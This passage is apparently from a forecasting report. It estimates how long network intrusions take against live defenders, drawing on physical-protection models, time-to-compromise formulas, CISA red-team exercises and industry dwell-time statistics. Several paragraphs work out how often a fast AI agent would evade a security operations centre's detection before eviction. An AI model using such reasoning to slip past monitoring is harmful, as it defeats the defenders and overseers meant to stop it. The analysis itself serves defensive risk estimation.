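EASI covers only one path at a time, while a real intruder can look for the weakest one, so the exercise has students compare paths. A later paper, *Stochastic multi path vulnerability assessment*, criticizes EASI for treating the critical detection point as fixed. When the paper's model draws the uncertain quantities at random, the point moves from one simulated attack to the next, and the probability of interruption varies more widely. JAEA (2014), Japan's atomic energy agency, has also looked for ways to include this uncertainty, and Rivera,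 Robinson and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology*, proposed a statistical treatment of the intruder's task times. Including the variation matters because guards who take 146 seconds on average to respond, when the intruder has 164 seconds of work left, are still late about a third of the time.

### Time-based security for computers

Sandia's own researchers have looked at whether the method extends to computers. Gordon and Wyss (2005) evaluated two approaches for sites where computers operate the physical security system. The security writer Winn Schwartau had already proposed a simpler rule for computer networks, which he set out for practitioners in *Time-based security explained* (1998):

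P > D + R

P is how long the protection holds, D is how long the defender takes to detect the attack, and R is how long the defender then takes to react. Schwartau illustrates the rule with a jewellery shop whose window offers no protection. Detection takes one second and the police need two minutes, so the robbers have 121 seconds. A window that resisted them for longer than that would satisfy the rule.

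In his slides, *Analogue Network Security*, Schwartau asks whether anyone could rate a firewall the way safes are rated. He doubts it, because networks keep changing, attackers find new flaws and staff make configuration errors. He therefore recommends setting protection time (P) to zero and measuring detection time plus reaction time (D + R), which is how long an intruder has before the defender stops them. He calls this the exposure time and uses it to measure a network's maximum risk.

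The time-horizon method now supplies some of what Schwartau thought was missing. AISI estimated that its simulated corporate network would take 20 hours of expert work, which gives a rough value of P for that network. A defender can compare this value with D + R, though it isn't a guarantee, since another intruder might find a shorter route. Detection time is now the harder quantity to estimate, because an organisation can time its reaction in a drill but doesn't know about the intruders it has never found.

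The rule also works badly with averages. Suppose the SOC has a constant chance per hour of detecting the intruder in the 40-hour network step, detects them after 30 hours on average, and then takes two hours to evict them. D + R is 32 hours, less than 40, so the network satisfies the rule. But the intruder still succeeds if they stay undetected for the first 38 hours, which happens 28% of the time. If eviction took 20 hours, they would need only 20 undetected hours and would succeed 51% of the time.

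Hour 38 is this network's critical detection point. The restart formula omits this point because it uses a single rate for detection and eviction, as if the SOC evicted the intruder as soon as it detected them. That approximation is good when the SOC takes two of the 40 hours to react, but poor when it takes 20.

### Measuring the time to compromise a computer

Other researchers tried to measure P directly. Erland Jonsson and Tomas Olovsson invited undergraduates to attack a distributed computer system and recorded their activity continuously. *Security intrusion process* (1997) divides the students' attacks into three phases. In the learning phase, successes are rare and mostly luck. In the standard phase, attackers try known methods and succeed much more often. In the third phase, they have run out of known methods and have to invent new ones, so successes are rare again.

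*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997) reports that the times between successful attacks during the standard phase roughly followed an exponential distribution, the pattern a constant rate of success produces. The model concerns preventive security, the two researchers' term for a system's own ability to withstand attack, and it has no defender who responds. An estimator can still use the phases. An intruder who has learned how a network works may not have to repeat the learning phase after an eviction, so the second attempt may be shorter than the first.

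Idaho National Laboratory, which works on the security of industrial control systems, needed a number it could calculate without an experiment. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, estimate the expected time to break into one component from its known flaws and the attacker's skill:

T = t₁P₁ + t₂(1 − P₁)(1 − u) + t₃u(1 − P₁)

P₁ is the chance that the attacker already has a working tool for one of the flaws, in which case the attack takes t₁, or one day. Otherwise the attacker looks for a tool or writes one, which takes an expected t₂. If that fails, which has probability u, the attacker waits an expected t₃ for a usable new flaw. McQueen and colleagues used a beta distribution for the first process, a gamma for the second and an exponential for the third. They chose the first two for their plausible shapes and did not fit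 them to attack times, and the final formula uses only the averages.

Their case study was a small industrial control system whose most exposed component had 19 known flaws. For an expert, P₁ is about 0.60, t₂ is 5.8 days, and u is zero because the model assumes an expert can exploit every known flaw. The expected time is 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 5.8, or about 2.9 days. A novice would need 55.5 days. Security improvements removed 86% of the known flaws in the whole system but left 11 on this component, so the expert's time rose only to 3.8 days. With no known flaws, the expert would need 21 days.

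The days in these estimates mix working time and elapsed time. The one day for t₁ is an eight-hour working day, which McQueen and colleagues call a somewhat arbitrary choice. They based it partly on Jonsson's finding that pairs of non-professionals needed about four hours per successful attack, though it was unclear whether that meant four hours in total or four hours each. The 5.8 days, however, are the average calendar time between the announcement of a flaw and the release of code that exploits it. Converting 2.9 days into 23 hours of expert work would therefore count time spent waiting for other people to release code as working time.

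In the model, nobody notices the attack, and defenders affect the result only by removing flaws beforehand. McQueen and colleagues do suggest that decoy flaws could waste attackers' time and raise alarms. They acknowledge that they had not validated the results and that they wrongly assumed available tools are spread evenly over all flaws.

The model has nevertheless had many successors. Zieger, Freiling and Kossakowski (2018), in *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation*, call it one of the most successful measures of its kind, but they found mathematical and methodological faults and published a corrected version. Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt, in *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities*, updated it for control systems. *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise* extends the idea from single components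 to whole networks, which it divides into zones, and offers the result as a way to compare security designs. Comparing two designs is safer than treating the result as a number of hours, because some errors in the assumptions will affect both designs equally.

In *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014), Hannes Holm analysed the intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. An exponential distribution fitted the intrusion times poorly. A Pareto distribution, which allows for some extremely long times, fitted the time to a computer's first intrusion better, and a log-normal distribution fitted the time between intrusions better. Later intrusions on the same computer also tended to follow more quickly than earlier ones.

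These computers were in everyday use, with their ordinary defences in place. But Holm measured the time between detected intrusions, so the data include long periods when nobody was attacking and omit every intrusion the defences missed. The pattern may also come from differences between computers. If each computer had its own constant intrusion rate, and these rates varied widely, the times to first intrusion could follow a Pareto distribution, and the computers with many intrusions would mostly be the vulnerable ones. Holm's result is therefore a reason not to assume the same rate for every target, but it does not show that an intruder's second attempt on a given network is easier.

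### Applying these methods to a scenario step

Some later models combine the attacker's work with detection. *Intrusion process modeling for security quantification* divides an intrusion into phases, each of which takes the attacker some time and may end in detection. *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024), from the American defence research organisation CNA, also models both sides and compares its results with real data. In its model, an intrusion succeeds only if the intruder is several orders of magnitude better at avoiding detection than the defender is at detecting intruders.

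If an intrusion gives the defender 1,000 independent chances to notice it, the probability of detection at each one must be below about 1 in 1,400 for the intruder to have at least an even chance of staying hidden. A long step can therefore be very risky even if every action in it is almost safe, and an estimator who considers only the risk of a typical action will miss this.

EASI's most useful idea is to count the work that remains after an alarm. For the network step, an estimator would ask how long the SOC needs to evict an intruder after noticing them, and then how likely the intruder is to stay undetected until less than that much work remains. Work before a likely alarm and work after it should be estimated separately, because an extra hour has a different effect in each.

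Timing detection and reaction separately also changes the value of speed. If the SOC takes two hours to react, an AI agent that works ten times as fast as a person needs to stay undetected for only the first two of its four hours. If the SOC still takes 30 hours on average to detect an intruder, the agent succeeds 94% of the time, compared with 28% for the person. Even if working faster makes the agent ten times as easy to detect, it succeeds 51% of the time. Speed and detectability cancelled out when eviction was instant, but here the agent keeps an advantage because the SOC's reaction time is unchanged.

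Physical-protection methods are harder to apply when an intruder can try repeatedly. In the original Sandia exercise, an intruder who could keep returning under the same conditions would succeed after about two attempts on average. In practice, a nuclear site would change its conditions after an attempted sabotage, and the intruder would probably be in prison. Network intruders often can return, so an estimator has to decide how much the defender changes between attempts, which EASI does not estimate.

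The time an attacker needs to compromise a component also changes. McQueen and colleagues note that it falls as people discover new flaws, unless the owner keeps installing patches or disabling vulnerable services. An estimate for attacking a network therefore needs a date, even if it assumes that no one opposes the attacker, whereas a safe's rating goes out of date only when burglars get better tools.

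## What do red-team exercises show about the time defenders add?

A red team usually attacks a working network without its SOC knowing about the test. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs such exercises and occasionally publishes the results. In August 2026 it published an advisory, "A Tale of Two SOCs", on two exercises it had run at the same time with similar methods. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) identifies the targets as a government services organisation (Organisation A) and a water and wastewater organisation (Organisation B).

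At Organisation A, the team found a web application that still had its default passwords. The team used it to send phishing emails from an internal address, tricking people into running harmful software, and gained a foothold on four workstations. It then took control of the accounts and computers across the organisation's Windows domain and reached three sensitive business systems.

The SOC did receive alerts. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that these were low or medium severity and that thousands of false alarms obscured them. Analysts examined one real alert but dismissed it because they couldn't find out who owned the server. According to *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026), Organisation A learned of the intrusion only when CISA reported it afterwards.

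At Organisation B, three employees clicked a link in a phishing email. The SOC quarantined their workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. Trusted agents, the few employees who knew about the exercise, then gave the red team access to an ordinary computer, and the exercise continued as an assumed breach. From there, the red team took control of Organisation B's domain too.

### No single length for the opening step

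The first step is to gain a foothold that lasts long enough to be useful. At Organisation A, this took as long as the team spent on the web application and the emails. At Organisation B, the team never completed this step, so its duration is a censored observation. The two results cannot be meaningfully averaged, and a record of successful attempts would include only Organisation A.

The three quarantines give a rough detection rate. The team held the workstations for 32 minutes in total and lost all three, which is one eviction per 10.7 minutes, or a λ of about 5.6 per hour. At that rate, the team would have had about a 1 in 280 chance of keeping a workstation for an uninterrupted hour. Three machines from one phishing campaign are a tiny sample, and the first alert may have helped the SOC find the others. But even at a rate several times lower, an hour's work on a workstation would be unlikely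 to succeed.

Small differences in speed can also change the outcome. A 15-minute task would have succeeded on one of the three workstations, and a five-minute task on two. An AI agent that did the 15-minute task in one minute would have finished on all three, unless its speed made it easier to notice.

Paganini goes slightly too far in attributing the difference between the two organisations entirely to detection and response, because the attacks did not begin in the same way. Employees at Organisation A received emails from an internal address, which may have made them less suspicious and the security software less likely to flag the emails. The networks also differed. A comparison of only two organisations can't show how much of the difference came from the SOC alone, but Organisation A's failure to act on real alerts clearly contributed.

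WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) attributes Organisation B's better performance to analysts who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act quickly, not to a bigger budget. An estimator therefore can't infer a detection rate from what an organisation spends on security. The alerts an organisation receives are also a poor guide, since Organisation A received alerts but did not respond effectively.

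### What the supplied foothold leaves out

The red team gained full control of the domain at both organisations. At Organisation B, however, the fast SOC had stopped the attack, and the exercise continued because the trusted agents gave the team what it had failed to obtain itself. A forecaster who recorded only the final result would wrongly conclude that the SOC made no difference.

When trusted agents supply the foothold, the exercise record leaves out the time the team would have spent starting over after failed attempts. Suppose a new phishing campaign takes a week to prepare and has a one in ten chance of producing a lasting foothold. The team would then need ten weeks on average, none of which would appear in the record. If the SOC and the employees became more alert after each campaign, the team might never have got in. These numbers are invented, and the real ones can't be estimated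 from records of the later steps.

An assumed breach is still a sensible way to test the rest of a network, because it stops one good defence from hiding weaknesses elsewhere. For example, Organisation B had stored an important password in plain text, which CISA would not have found if the exercise had ended with the phishing emails. The exercise measures how the later steps go given a foothold, so an estimator has to combine its result with a separate estimate for gaining the foothold.

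The later steps also show that a SOC's detection rate varies with what the attacker is doing. At 5.6 evictions per hour, the supplied foothold would have lasted about 11 minutes on average, yet the team used it to take over the domain and reach business systems and the cloud. If the SOC was free to quarantine the supplied computer, it was much worse at noticing activity inside the network than at catching phishing. Paganini notes that some of the SOC's cloud alerts worked, but only after the team already had access.

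The SOC reacted again when the red team reached a gateway to the systems that control physical equipment, and it quarantined that machine. But the gateway had no outgoing internet connection, so the red team's software could not have contacted its operators anyway. An estimator who attributed the whole delay to the SOC would overestimate what the SOC added, because this fixed barrier was also in the way.

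### Three earlier exercises

CISA's earlier advisories give longer times. CISA (2023) describes an exercise at a large infrastructure organisation in 2022. In its advisory on SILENTSHIELD, a programme that simulates long intrusions by foreign states, CISA describes a 2023 exercise at a federal agency. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, an advisory from 2024, covers another infrastructure organisation. In all three, someone involved in the exercise decided when the covert attack would end:

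| Exercise | Total length | What ended the covert attack |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure organisation, 2022 | Three months | The scheduled phase ended before the team reached either of its two target systems |
| Federal agency, 2023 | About eight months, including three of collaboration | The team told the SOC about the attack after five months |
| Infrastructure organisation, advisory from 2024 | About three months | The team and the trusted agents agreed that the defenders would stop evicting it |

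The five months at the federal agency ended when the team, which had already achieved its first objectives, began to imitate less skilled attackers to attract attention. Five months is therefore an upper limit on the time the team needed for those objectives, and a lower limit on the time the SOC would have needed to respond by itself.

The agency's staff and software did detect parts of the attack, but nobody used those detections to evict the red team from the network. Security software quarantined several of the team's tools, including the first phishing payload, but the SOC didn't always review such alerts. System administrators spent weeks investigating odd behaviour on some servers without the SOC knowing. The team noticed the investigation and re-established its access elsewhere.

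Five months without an eviction puts a rough upper limit on λ. If the rate had been constant and above about 0.0008 per hour, an eviction in that time would have been at least 95% likely. At 0.0008, an intruder who needs 40 uninterrupted hours succeeds 97% of the time. For this agency in 2023, the opposed length of the 40-hour network step was therefore close to its unopposed length. Organisation B quarantined the phished workstations at about 7,000 times this limit, but that rate covers only the opening step.

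A constant rate probably doesn't describe the agency well. It kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days and kept quarantined files for only 30, so evidence of the team's arrival was disappearing while the team was still there. An intruder who survives the first few months at such an organisation may become harder to trace. The agency began to learn quickly only after CISA told it about the attack. During the collaboration phase, its response times for known methods improved measurably.

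### A fight over access

The 2024 advisory comes closest to showing how much evictions slow an attacker. The team first sent phishing emails to 13 people. One ran the team's software, but a security product the team didn't know about blocked it. Nobody read the product's alert, so the block was a fixed barrier rather than a response by the defenders. The team then got in through an opening that an earlier security test had left on a web server. Within a week it had lasting access to four Linux servers. About two weeks after getting in, it controlled a domain controller, a server that manages accounts on a Windows network.

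The defenders took the affected website off the public internet but left the server running. A week later they declared an incident, and over several weeks they removed the red team from all but four machines. CISA acknowledges that the team spent "significant time and resources" keeping its access, and that the defenders delayed it in reaching many of the sensitive systems. CISA does not quantify the effort or the delay.

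The evictions were partial, so the team never had to start again from nothing. They happened mostly in the Linux part of the network, while much of the team's work on the Windows side went unnoticed. The restart formula assumes that each eviction destroys all progress, so it would overstate the delay here. It would be more accurate to model the work as four ten-hour parts that each survive an eviction than as one 40-hour stretch, but even that model leaves out the work of defending access the team already had.

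The team and the trusted agents then agreed that the defenders would watch and report but no longer evict the team. The rest of the attack faced almost no active opposition, although it is part of the same three-month record. Near the end, the team reached a screen for monitoring the organisation's equipment but stopped there because little time remained. It had also failed to find a path to the equipment itself. The lack of time was a scheduling limit, while the failure to find a path may have reflected a real barrier, so the two should not count as the same kind of failure.

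The 2022 exercise had the same mixture of outcomes. The team had a plan for reaching one of its two targets but ran out of time. At the other, a prompt for a second form of identification stopped the team, and the phase ended before it could try alternatives. An estimator can record both targets as "not reached within the phase" but not as "impossible", and the three months are little help in estimating how much longer either would have taken.

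### Staged events

After the covert phase of the 2022 exercise, the team staged 13 events to provoke a response. Ten drew no reported reaction. In one of the other three, antivirus software removed a file. In another, four employees reported what looked like ransomware. In the last, the defenders isolated a computer and sent it for examination. CISA therefore slightly overstates the failure when it says the organisation did not detect the team even when the team tried to trigger a response, but a single isolation in 13 events is a poor result.

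In the 2024 exercise, the team staged a similar set of events, and the organisation reacted to more of them. Some reactions were automatic and did not lead to an investigation. For example, the system removed new accounts from a group of administrators, but nobody noticed that an intruder had created the accounts. Counting every reaction as a detection would therefore overstate how many of the events the SOC detected.

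In an event resembling the last part of the network step, the team sent a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of each organisation's network. Nobody reacted at the first organisation. At the second, the first attempt failed, probably because a filter blocked it, but the second succeeded. The defenders blocked the connection and removed the team's access to that machine hours later. If the intruder only wanted to copy the data, the task was already finished and this response added no time. If the intruder needed to return for more, the same response would have added the time needed to regain access.

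Staged events are more useful for comparing defenders than the total length of an exercise, because a team can repeat them at many organisations and record the reaction time for each. But the team wants these events to attract attention, so defenders notice a larger share of them than they would of the actions of an intruder trying to stay hidden. An estimator could use that share as an upper limit on the chance that the same defender notices a quieter action.

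### How the rules set the recorded time

Exercises have a fixed length because the red team has other clients and the organisation wants a report. CISA planned around periods of months, and commercial teams often sell a set number of days. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected financial firms to undergo red-team tests, and its accompanying technical rules set a minimum of 12 weeks for the active attack phase. The European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework, which the rules build on, now has the same minimum.

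Twelve weeks is 2,016 hours of elapsed time. A team could complete a 40-hour step in 2% of that, or spread it over the whole period to attract less attention. Across many of these tests, attack phases would last about 12 weeks or longer however difficult the targets were, so their length is not evidence that attacking a bank takes three months.

The EU rules also allow help when a team gets stuck. People at the firm who know about the test can give the attackers information or access, which testers call a leg-up, so that the remaining time isn't wasted. This shortens the hardest steps most. Suppose a step would take 30 days on average without help, with a constant daily chance of success, and the firm gets any unfinished team past it after ten days. The recorded average is then 8.5 days, and 28% of teams finish without help.

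The firm could recover the true average if it recorded which teams received help. Dividing the total time all teams spent on the step by the number of teams that finished unaided gives 30 days again. This correction assumes that the chance of success is constant. If some teams were on a path that could never work, the firm could not tell, even from perfect records of the first ten days, how long they would take to find another.

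Less visible help can also distort the times. In the 2024 exercise, the trusted agents told the team which parts of the network contained sensitive systems. A real intruder might have spent days looking for those systems, or might have had better information from an insider. The team's times reflect partial information about the network, so an estimator has to decide how much the attacker in their scenario would know.

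The rules of an exercise can also help the defenders. When CISA's team found the open way into the 2024 organisation, it reported the weakness because it was so serious. That report started the hunt that led to the weeks of evictions. A real intruder would not have reported it, so the record probably makes the defenders look faster than they would have been. The team also reported the flaw it had used to get into the federal agency, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the available patch and did not investigate the affected servers thoroughly.

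An exercise can also make defenders more cautious about acting. In the 2024 exercise, the organisation would have had to shut down one server to remove the red team from it fully, which would have interrupted hundreds of systems. CISA believes the organisation would have had to do this in a real compromise. The exercise record therefore omits one of the strongest responses available and the disruption that might have made managers hesitate to use it.

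### Calendar time and operator hours

None of the three earlier advisories states how many people were on the red team or how many hours they worked. The clearest attack time in them is the two weeks between first access and reaching the domain controller in the 2024 exercise. Two weeks could mean 40 hours of work if one person worked half days, or 400 if five people worked full time. That is a tenfold range, even without estimating how much of the time went on evading or fighting the defenders.

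The calendar time also includes waiting. After the same team gained access to some administrators' workstations, it kept that access for several weeks and checked periodically whether anyone had connected the machines to a more sensitive network. Those weeks may have contained only a few hours of work. A time-horizon comparison requires the number of hours worked, while the SOC's chance of noticing the intruder depends partly on how many weeks the intruder had access. An estimator who has only the calendar time can roughly guess the chance of detection but has very little basis for estimating the hours worked.

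Competitions with live opponents could provide better data. In Locked Shields, an annual exercise run by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, many teams defend copies of the same simulated network against a common red team. Using identical networks removes the main problem with comparing CISA's two organisations. In the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams keep a small company's systems running while professionals attack them. Both events last only a few days, so they cannot measure a slow intrusion, and the defenders know that an attack is coming.

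The organisers also design these events to train and rank defenders. Teams earn points for keeping services running and handling attacks well, so the scores don't measure how long attackers worked. In a 2012 study, Hannes Holm and two colleagues did extract attack times from an international exercise with more than 100 participants. Across 34 successful attacks, standard severity scores for the software flaws did not predict the times accurately. But these times exclude the hours attackers spent on systems they never broke into.

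### Using response times

The response times in CISA's exercises are more informative than the attack times. They range from two minutes at Organisation B to more than five months at the federal agency, a factor of about 100,000. The 2024 organisation took hours to react to the copied data and a week to move from its first countermeasures to declaring an incident. These figures measure different events, so they do not form a distribution, but they rule out a single "defender multiplier" for all networks.

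The five organisations also don't show how common each kind of defender is. We can't conclude from them, for example, that one network in five has a SOC that reacts within minutes. Starks describes the process for the 2026 exercises as voluntary and by request, and notes that CISA has published few such advisories since its first in 2023. Organisations that ask for a test may care more about security than average, or may already suspect a problem. CISA may also prefer to publish exercises that teach a clear lesson.

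An estimator who knows the target can use the exercises more directly by asking whether its SOC reviews every alert, has the authority to isolate machines and can see the whole network. If all three are true, an opening step that needs hours on an employee's workstation should have a low chance of success. If analysts ignore alerts or need permission to act, the unopposed time may be a reasonable starting point. Neither judgement gives the total hours an attacker would need, because nobody has recorded how often a team would have to try again at an organisation like B.

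To provide that number, a red team would have to log each member's working hours, how long it held each foothold, every eviction and any help it received. At least in some exercises, it would also have to keep trying after an eviction instead of accepting a supplied foothold. That would be expensive, and at a well-defended organisation the team might use its whole budget without getting in. Even a failed attempt would put a lower limit on the hours the defender had added.

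## Can attacker dwell time stand in for task length?

CISA has published only a few exercises, but security firms investigate hundreds of real intrusions a year and publish how long the intruders went unnoticed. The best-known figure is a median dwell time of 14 days in 2025. The intruder's own work can be much shorter or longer than the time it takes to be noticed, so this median doesn't show that stealing from a network is a 336-hour task. A task of that length would be about 20 times the 16-hour limit beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable.

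### Fourteen days, and how the figure got there

The 14 days come from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Mandiant, which belongs to Google, investigates breaches for the organisations that suffer them, and spent more than 500,000 hours doing so in 2025. Its median fell for most of the period since 2011 and has risen in the last two years:

| Year | 2011 | 2014 | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
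|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median dwell time (days) | 416 | 205 | 101 | 24 | 16 | 10 | 11 | 14 |

Dwell time is a poor stand-in for task length. It fell about 40-fold between 2011 and 2023, probably more because victims discovered intrusions sooner than because attackers worked faster. Organisations discovered 6% of Mandiant's 2011 cases themselves, compared with 52% in 2025. In CIO's *Firms detect breaches sooner, but attackers have gotten nastier*, Charles Carmakal of Mandiant said dwell time fell from 205 days in 2014 to 146 in 2015 because organisations had become better at spotting intruders and more intruders were boasting about what they had done.

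Ransomware gangs, who lock a victim's files and demand payment, have to announce themselves to get paid. Google Cloud named ransomware as one reason median dwell time fell to 10 days in 2023. In 2025, attackers told the victim about the intrusion in 14% of all Mandiant's cases, after a median of 7 days. The median was 9 days when the organisation found the intrusion itself and 25 days when an outsider, such as the police, reported it.

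Attackers announced the intrusion themselves in 44% of ransomware cases, and the median dwell time across all ransomware cases was 9 days. But only 13% of Mandiant's 2025 cases involved ransomware, so excluding them would probably lengthen the median for all cases by just a day or two.

Mandiant attributes the recent rise mainly to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who use false or stolen identities to get hired and earn money for the regime. Median dwell time was 122 days for each. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a Mandiant vice president's summary of the report, suggests that attackers have become better at evading defences. A change in the mix of cases seems at least as likely an explanation, since espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the groups Mandiant encountered, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%.

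Median dwell time fell from 10 days to 9 for intrusions that organisations detected themselves. It rose from 11 days to 25 for intrusions they learned of from outsiders, but the older figure seems to include attackers' own announcements, which usually come early.

### Other clocks

A second series, Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), reports a much shorter median dwell time of three days for 661 cases between November 2024 and October 2025. Organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees accounted for 84% of the cases, and customers who pay Sophos to monitor their networks accounted for 69%. The median was two days for monitored customers and five for the incident-response cases. With a smaller share of monitored customers, the overall median would have been closer to five days, even if attackers had behaved the same way.

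Breakout time covers a much earlier part of an intrusion, from first access to the first move onto another system. CrowdStrike (2026), another security firm, reports an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, with a fastest case of 27 seconds. It calls this a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes. The average covers only intruders who reached a second system, because those who lost the first one before moving on have no breakout time.

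Breakout time is more useful as a deadline for the defender than as a task length. The SOC at CISA's Organisation B took 2 to 20 minutes to quarantine a workstation, which was fast enough to stop an intruder with the average breakout time of 29 minutes but far too slow to stop one who broke out in 27 seconds.

Criminal groups also divide up attacks. One group gains access and hands it to another, which might then deploy ransomware. According to Kutscher, the median time from first access to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection, so this more than 1,300-fold drop does not mean the criminals work that much faster. The online edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) adds that the second group can then use this access whenever it likes. The 22 seconds therefore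 measure the time until the access becomes available, and the second group may not start work until much later.

None of these clocks stops when the attacker reaches their goal:

| Measure | Latest figure | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant's dwell time | Median of 14 days | First evidence of the intruder | Detection |
| Sophos's dwell time | Median of 3 days | Start of the attack | Detection |
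| CrowdStrike's breakout time | Average of 29 minutes | First access | First move to another system |
| Mandiant's hand-off time | Median of 22 seconds | First group's access | Second group has access |

All three firms sell security services and draw on their own cases. CrowdStrike's announcement ends with an offer of a free trial, and Sophos's finding that monitored customers detect intruders sooner also helps sell its monitoring. That is no reason to think the numbers are false, and Sophos publishes a redacted version of its data for others to check. But customers who pay for monitoring may also be more careful in other ways, so the gap between two days and five isn't necessarily due to the service.

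The firms can also change what they count. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) notes that CrowdStrike's August 2026 report included automated attacks for the first time. Earlier editions had counted only intrusions with a person at the keyboard. The change affects the report's count of intrusions, which rose by about 4%. If a firm similarly changed which intrusions it included in its time figures, attackers could appear to have sped up or slowed down.

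### Detection is not the attacker's finishing line

An intruder may finish long before anyone notices. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) describes a 2025 intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of first access. If the victim had found out two weeks later, the dwell time would have been 14 days, however quickly the theft was over. Another intruder might be caught on the ninth day while still looking for the right server. The dwell time would then be nine days, but the time needed to finish the job would be unknown.

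Red teams do record when they reach their objectives. Google Cloud reports that Mandiant's teams need five to seven days on average, compared with the 10-day median dwell time for 2023. This suggests that many real intruders had more time than they needed, although the red teams attacked different networks and may have been more skilled.

In Sophos's cases, data left the network about 79 hours after the attack began and just under two hours before detection. The theft may have led to the detection, or ransomware launched soon afterwards may have revealed the intruder. In either case, dwell time is close to the elapsed time of the whole attack. However, these figures cover only cases in which data left the network, so they exclude intruders whom defenders stopped earlier.

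Mandiant's closest figure to a completion time is the five-day median for ransomware cases in which the attackers announced themselves, because a ransom note usually means they have achieved their goal. This figure covers only attackers who got that far. Organisations discovered another 41% of ransomware cases themselves, after a median of 12 days. Slow attackers are probably over-represented in that group because defenders have more time to find them, so five days is likely too short an estimate for all ransomware attackers.

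Dwell time also leaves out attackers' work before the compromise, such as preparing phishing emails. In 30% of Mandiant's ransomware cases with a known entry route, the attackers used a foothold that another group had gained. Mandiant notes that its ransomware data do not include what the first group did before the hand-off, so the nine-day median may also omit some of the work inside the network.

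### Days on the network include waiting

Even if dwell time ended exactly when the attacker finished, it would still measure elapsed time. It would overstate the working time about a hundredfold for an intruder who spent 15 minutes a day on the network for three weeks.

Dwell time can also include waiting for a good moment to attack. Sophos found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours, which it defines as 8 am to 6 pm, Monday to Friday. Those hours make up 50 of the 168 in a week, so about 70% of launches would fall outside them by chance. The difference suggests that some gangs wait for the office to empty. A gang that is ready at 10 am but waits until midnight adds 14 hours to its dwell time without doing any more work. For data theft, the share outside business hours is 79%, much closer to what chance would produce.

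The early part of an attack can be fast even when the whole attack takes days. In Sophos's cases, a median of 3.4 hours passed before attackers first tried to reach Active Directory, the system that manages accounts on a Windows network. The published medians don't measure how much of the remaining time attackers spent working.

### Intrusions missing from the record

An intrusion enters these statistics only if someone finds it and a security firm investigates it. Carmakal said in the CIO article that Mandiant's statistics would not include a breach that an organisation detected and shut down within days on its own. Mandiant also kept separate figures for the customers it monitored continuously. Many quick detections are therefore missing, as are all the intrusions that nobody found.

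A small invented data set shows how much this can matter. Suppose victims find seven intruders after 2, 5, 9, 14, 30, 60 and 120 days, and call in a security firm each time. Four more intruders stay for over 120 days and nobody ever finds them. Some other intruders lose their access within an hour, and the victims don't bother to call anyone. The median depends on which of these cases the firm knows about:

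| Intrusions counted | Number | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Only the seven investigated | 7 | 14 days |
| Adding the four never found | 11 | 60 days |
| Also adding four stopped within an hour | 15 | 14 days |
| Adding ten stopped within an hour instead of four | 21 | 2 days |

Leaving out the undetected cases makes the median too short, and leaving out the quick blocks makes it too long. In the third row, the two errors happen to cancel. The security firm sees the same seven cases in every row, so it cannot tell from its own records which row is correct.

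The effect of undetected cases also depends on how long the intruders stay. Each case is a censored observation, because detection would have taken longer than the intruder stayed. If the four had copied files and left after one day, we would know only that detecting them takes more than a day. A standard correction for censoring would then leave the median at 14 days. Sophos's investigators often see thieves enter quietly, take data and leave without making contact, so short, unnoticed visits are probably common.

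Evidence of an intrusion's start can be missing too. Mandiant counts dwell time from the first evidence of malicious activity, and organisations often delete old logs. Kutscher gives dwell times of nearly 400 days for intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers hidden access to network equipment, but many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. If no older evidence survives, an intrusion that began 400 days ago may appear to have begun 90 days ago. Sophos found firewalls that by default kept logs for seven days or even 24 hours. It also set aside cases it could not clarify, which may include some of those with the poorest logs.

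Each annual report groups intrusions by when the firm investigated them, which shortens the median dwell time when attacks are becoming more common. For example, say attacks double every year, and victims find half of them at once and the other half a year later. If there are 100 attacks this year, victims find 50 of them at once, along with 25 of last year's 50. Two thirds of the cases in this year's report are therefore quick detections, although the true share is half.

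### One median for very different goals

A ransomware gang wants to finish and get paid, while a spy may want to keep reading a target's email for as long as possible. An IT worker with a false identity wants to stay employed, and Mandiant found several who had lasted more than a year. It makes little sense to ask how many hours that task takes, because the worker has no reason to stop.

The overall median of 14 days describes none of these groups well. It is longer than the nine days for ransomware and much shorter than the 122 days for espionage. If espionage makes up a larger share of next year's cases, the median may rise again even if dwell time for each kind of attacker stays the same.

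The median is also a poor guide to the longest intrusions. In 2025, 41.5% of Mandiant's cases were detected within a week, but 11.6% lasted more than six months. Even if every case had the shortest dwell time in its published bracket, the average would be about 45 days, more than three times the 14-day median. From 2024 to 2025, the median rose from 11 days to 14 even though the share of cases lasting more than six months fell from 13.4% to 11.6%.

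Unusually long dwell times may matter more than typical ones to a forecaster worried about a catastrophe. If every network detected intruders after about 14 days, an intruder who needs three months of undisturbed access would seem to have almost no chance. But in Mandiant's data, at least one recorded intruder in nine had more than twice that long.

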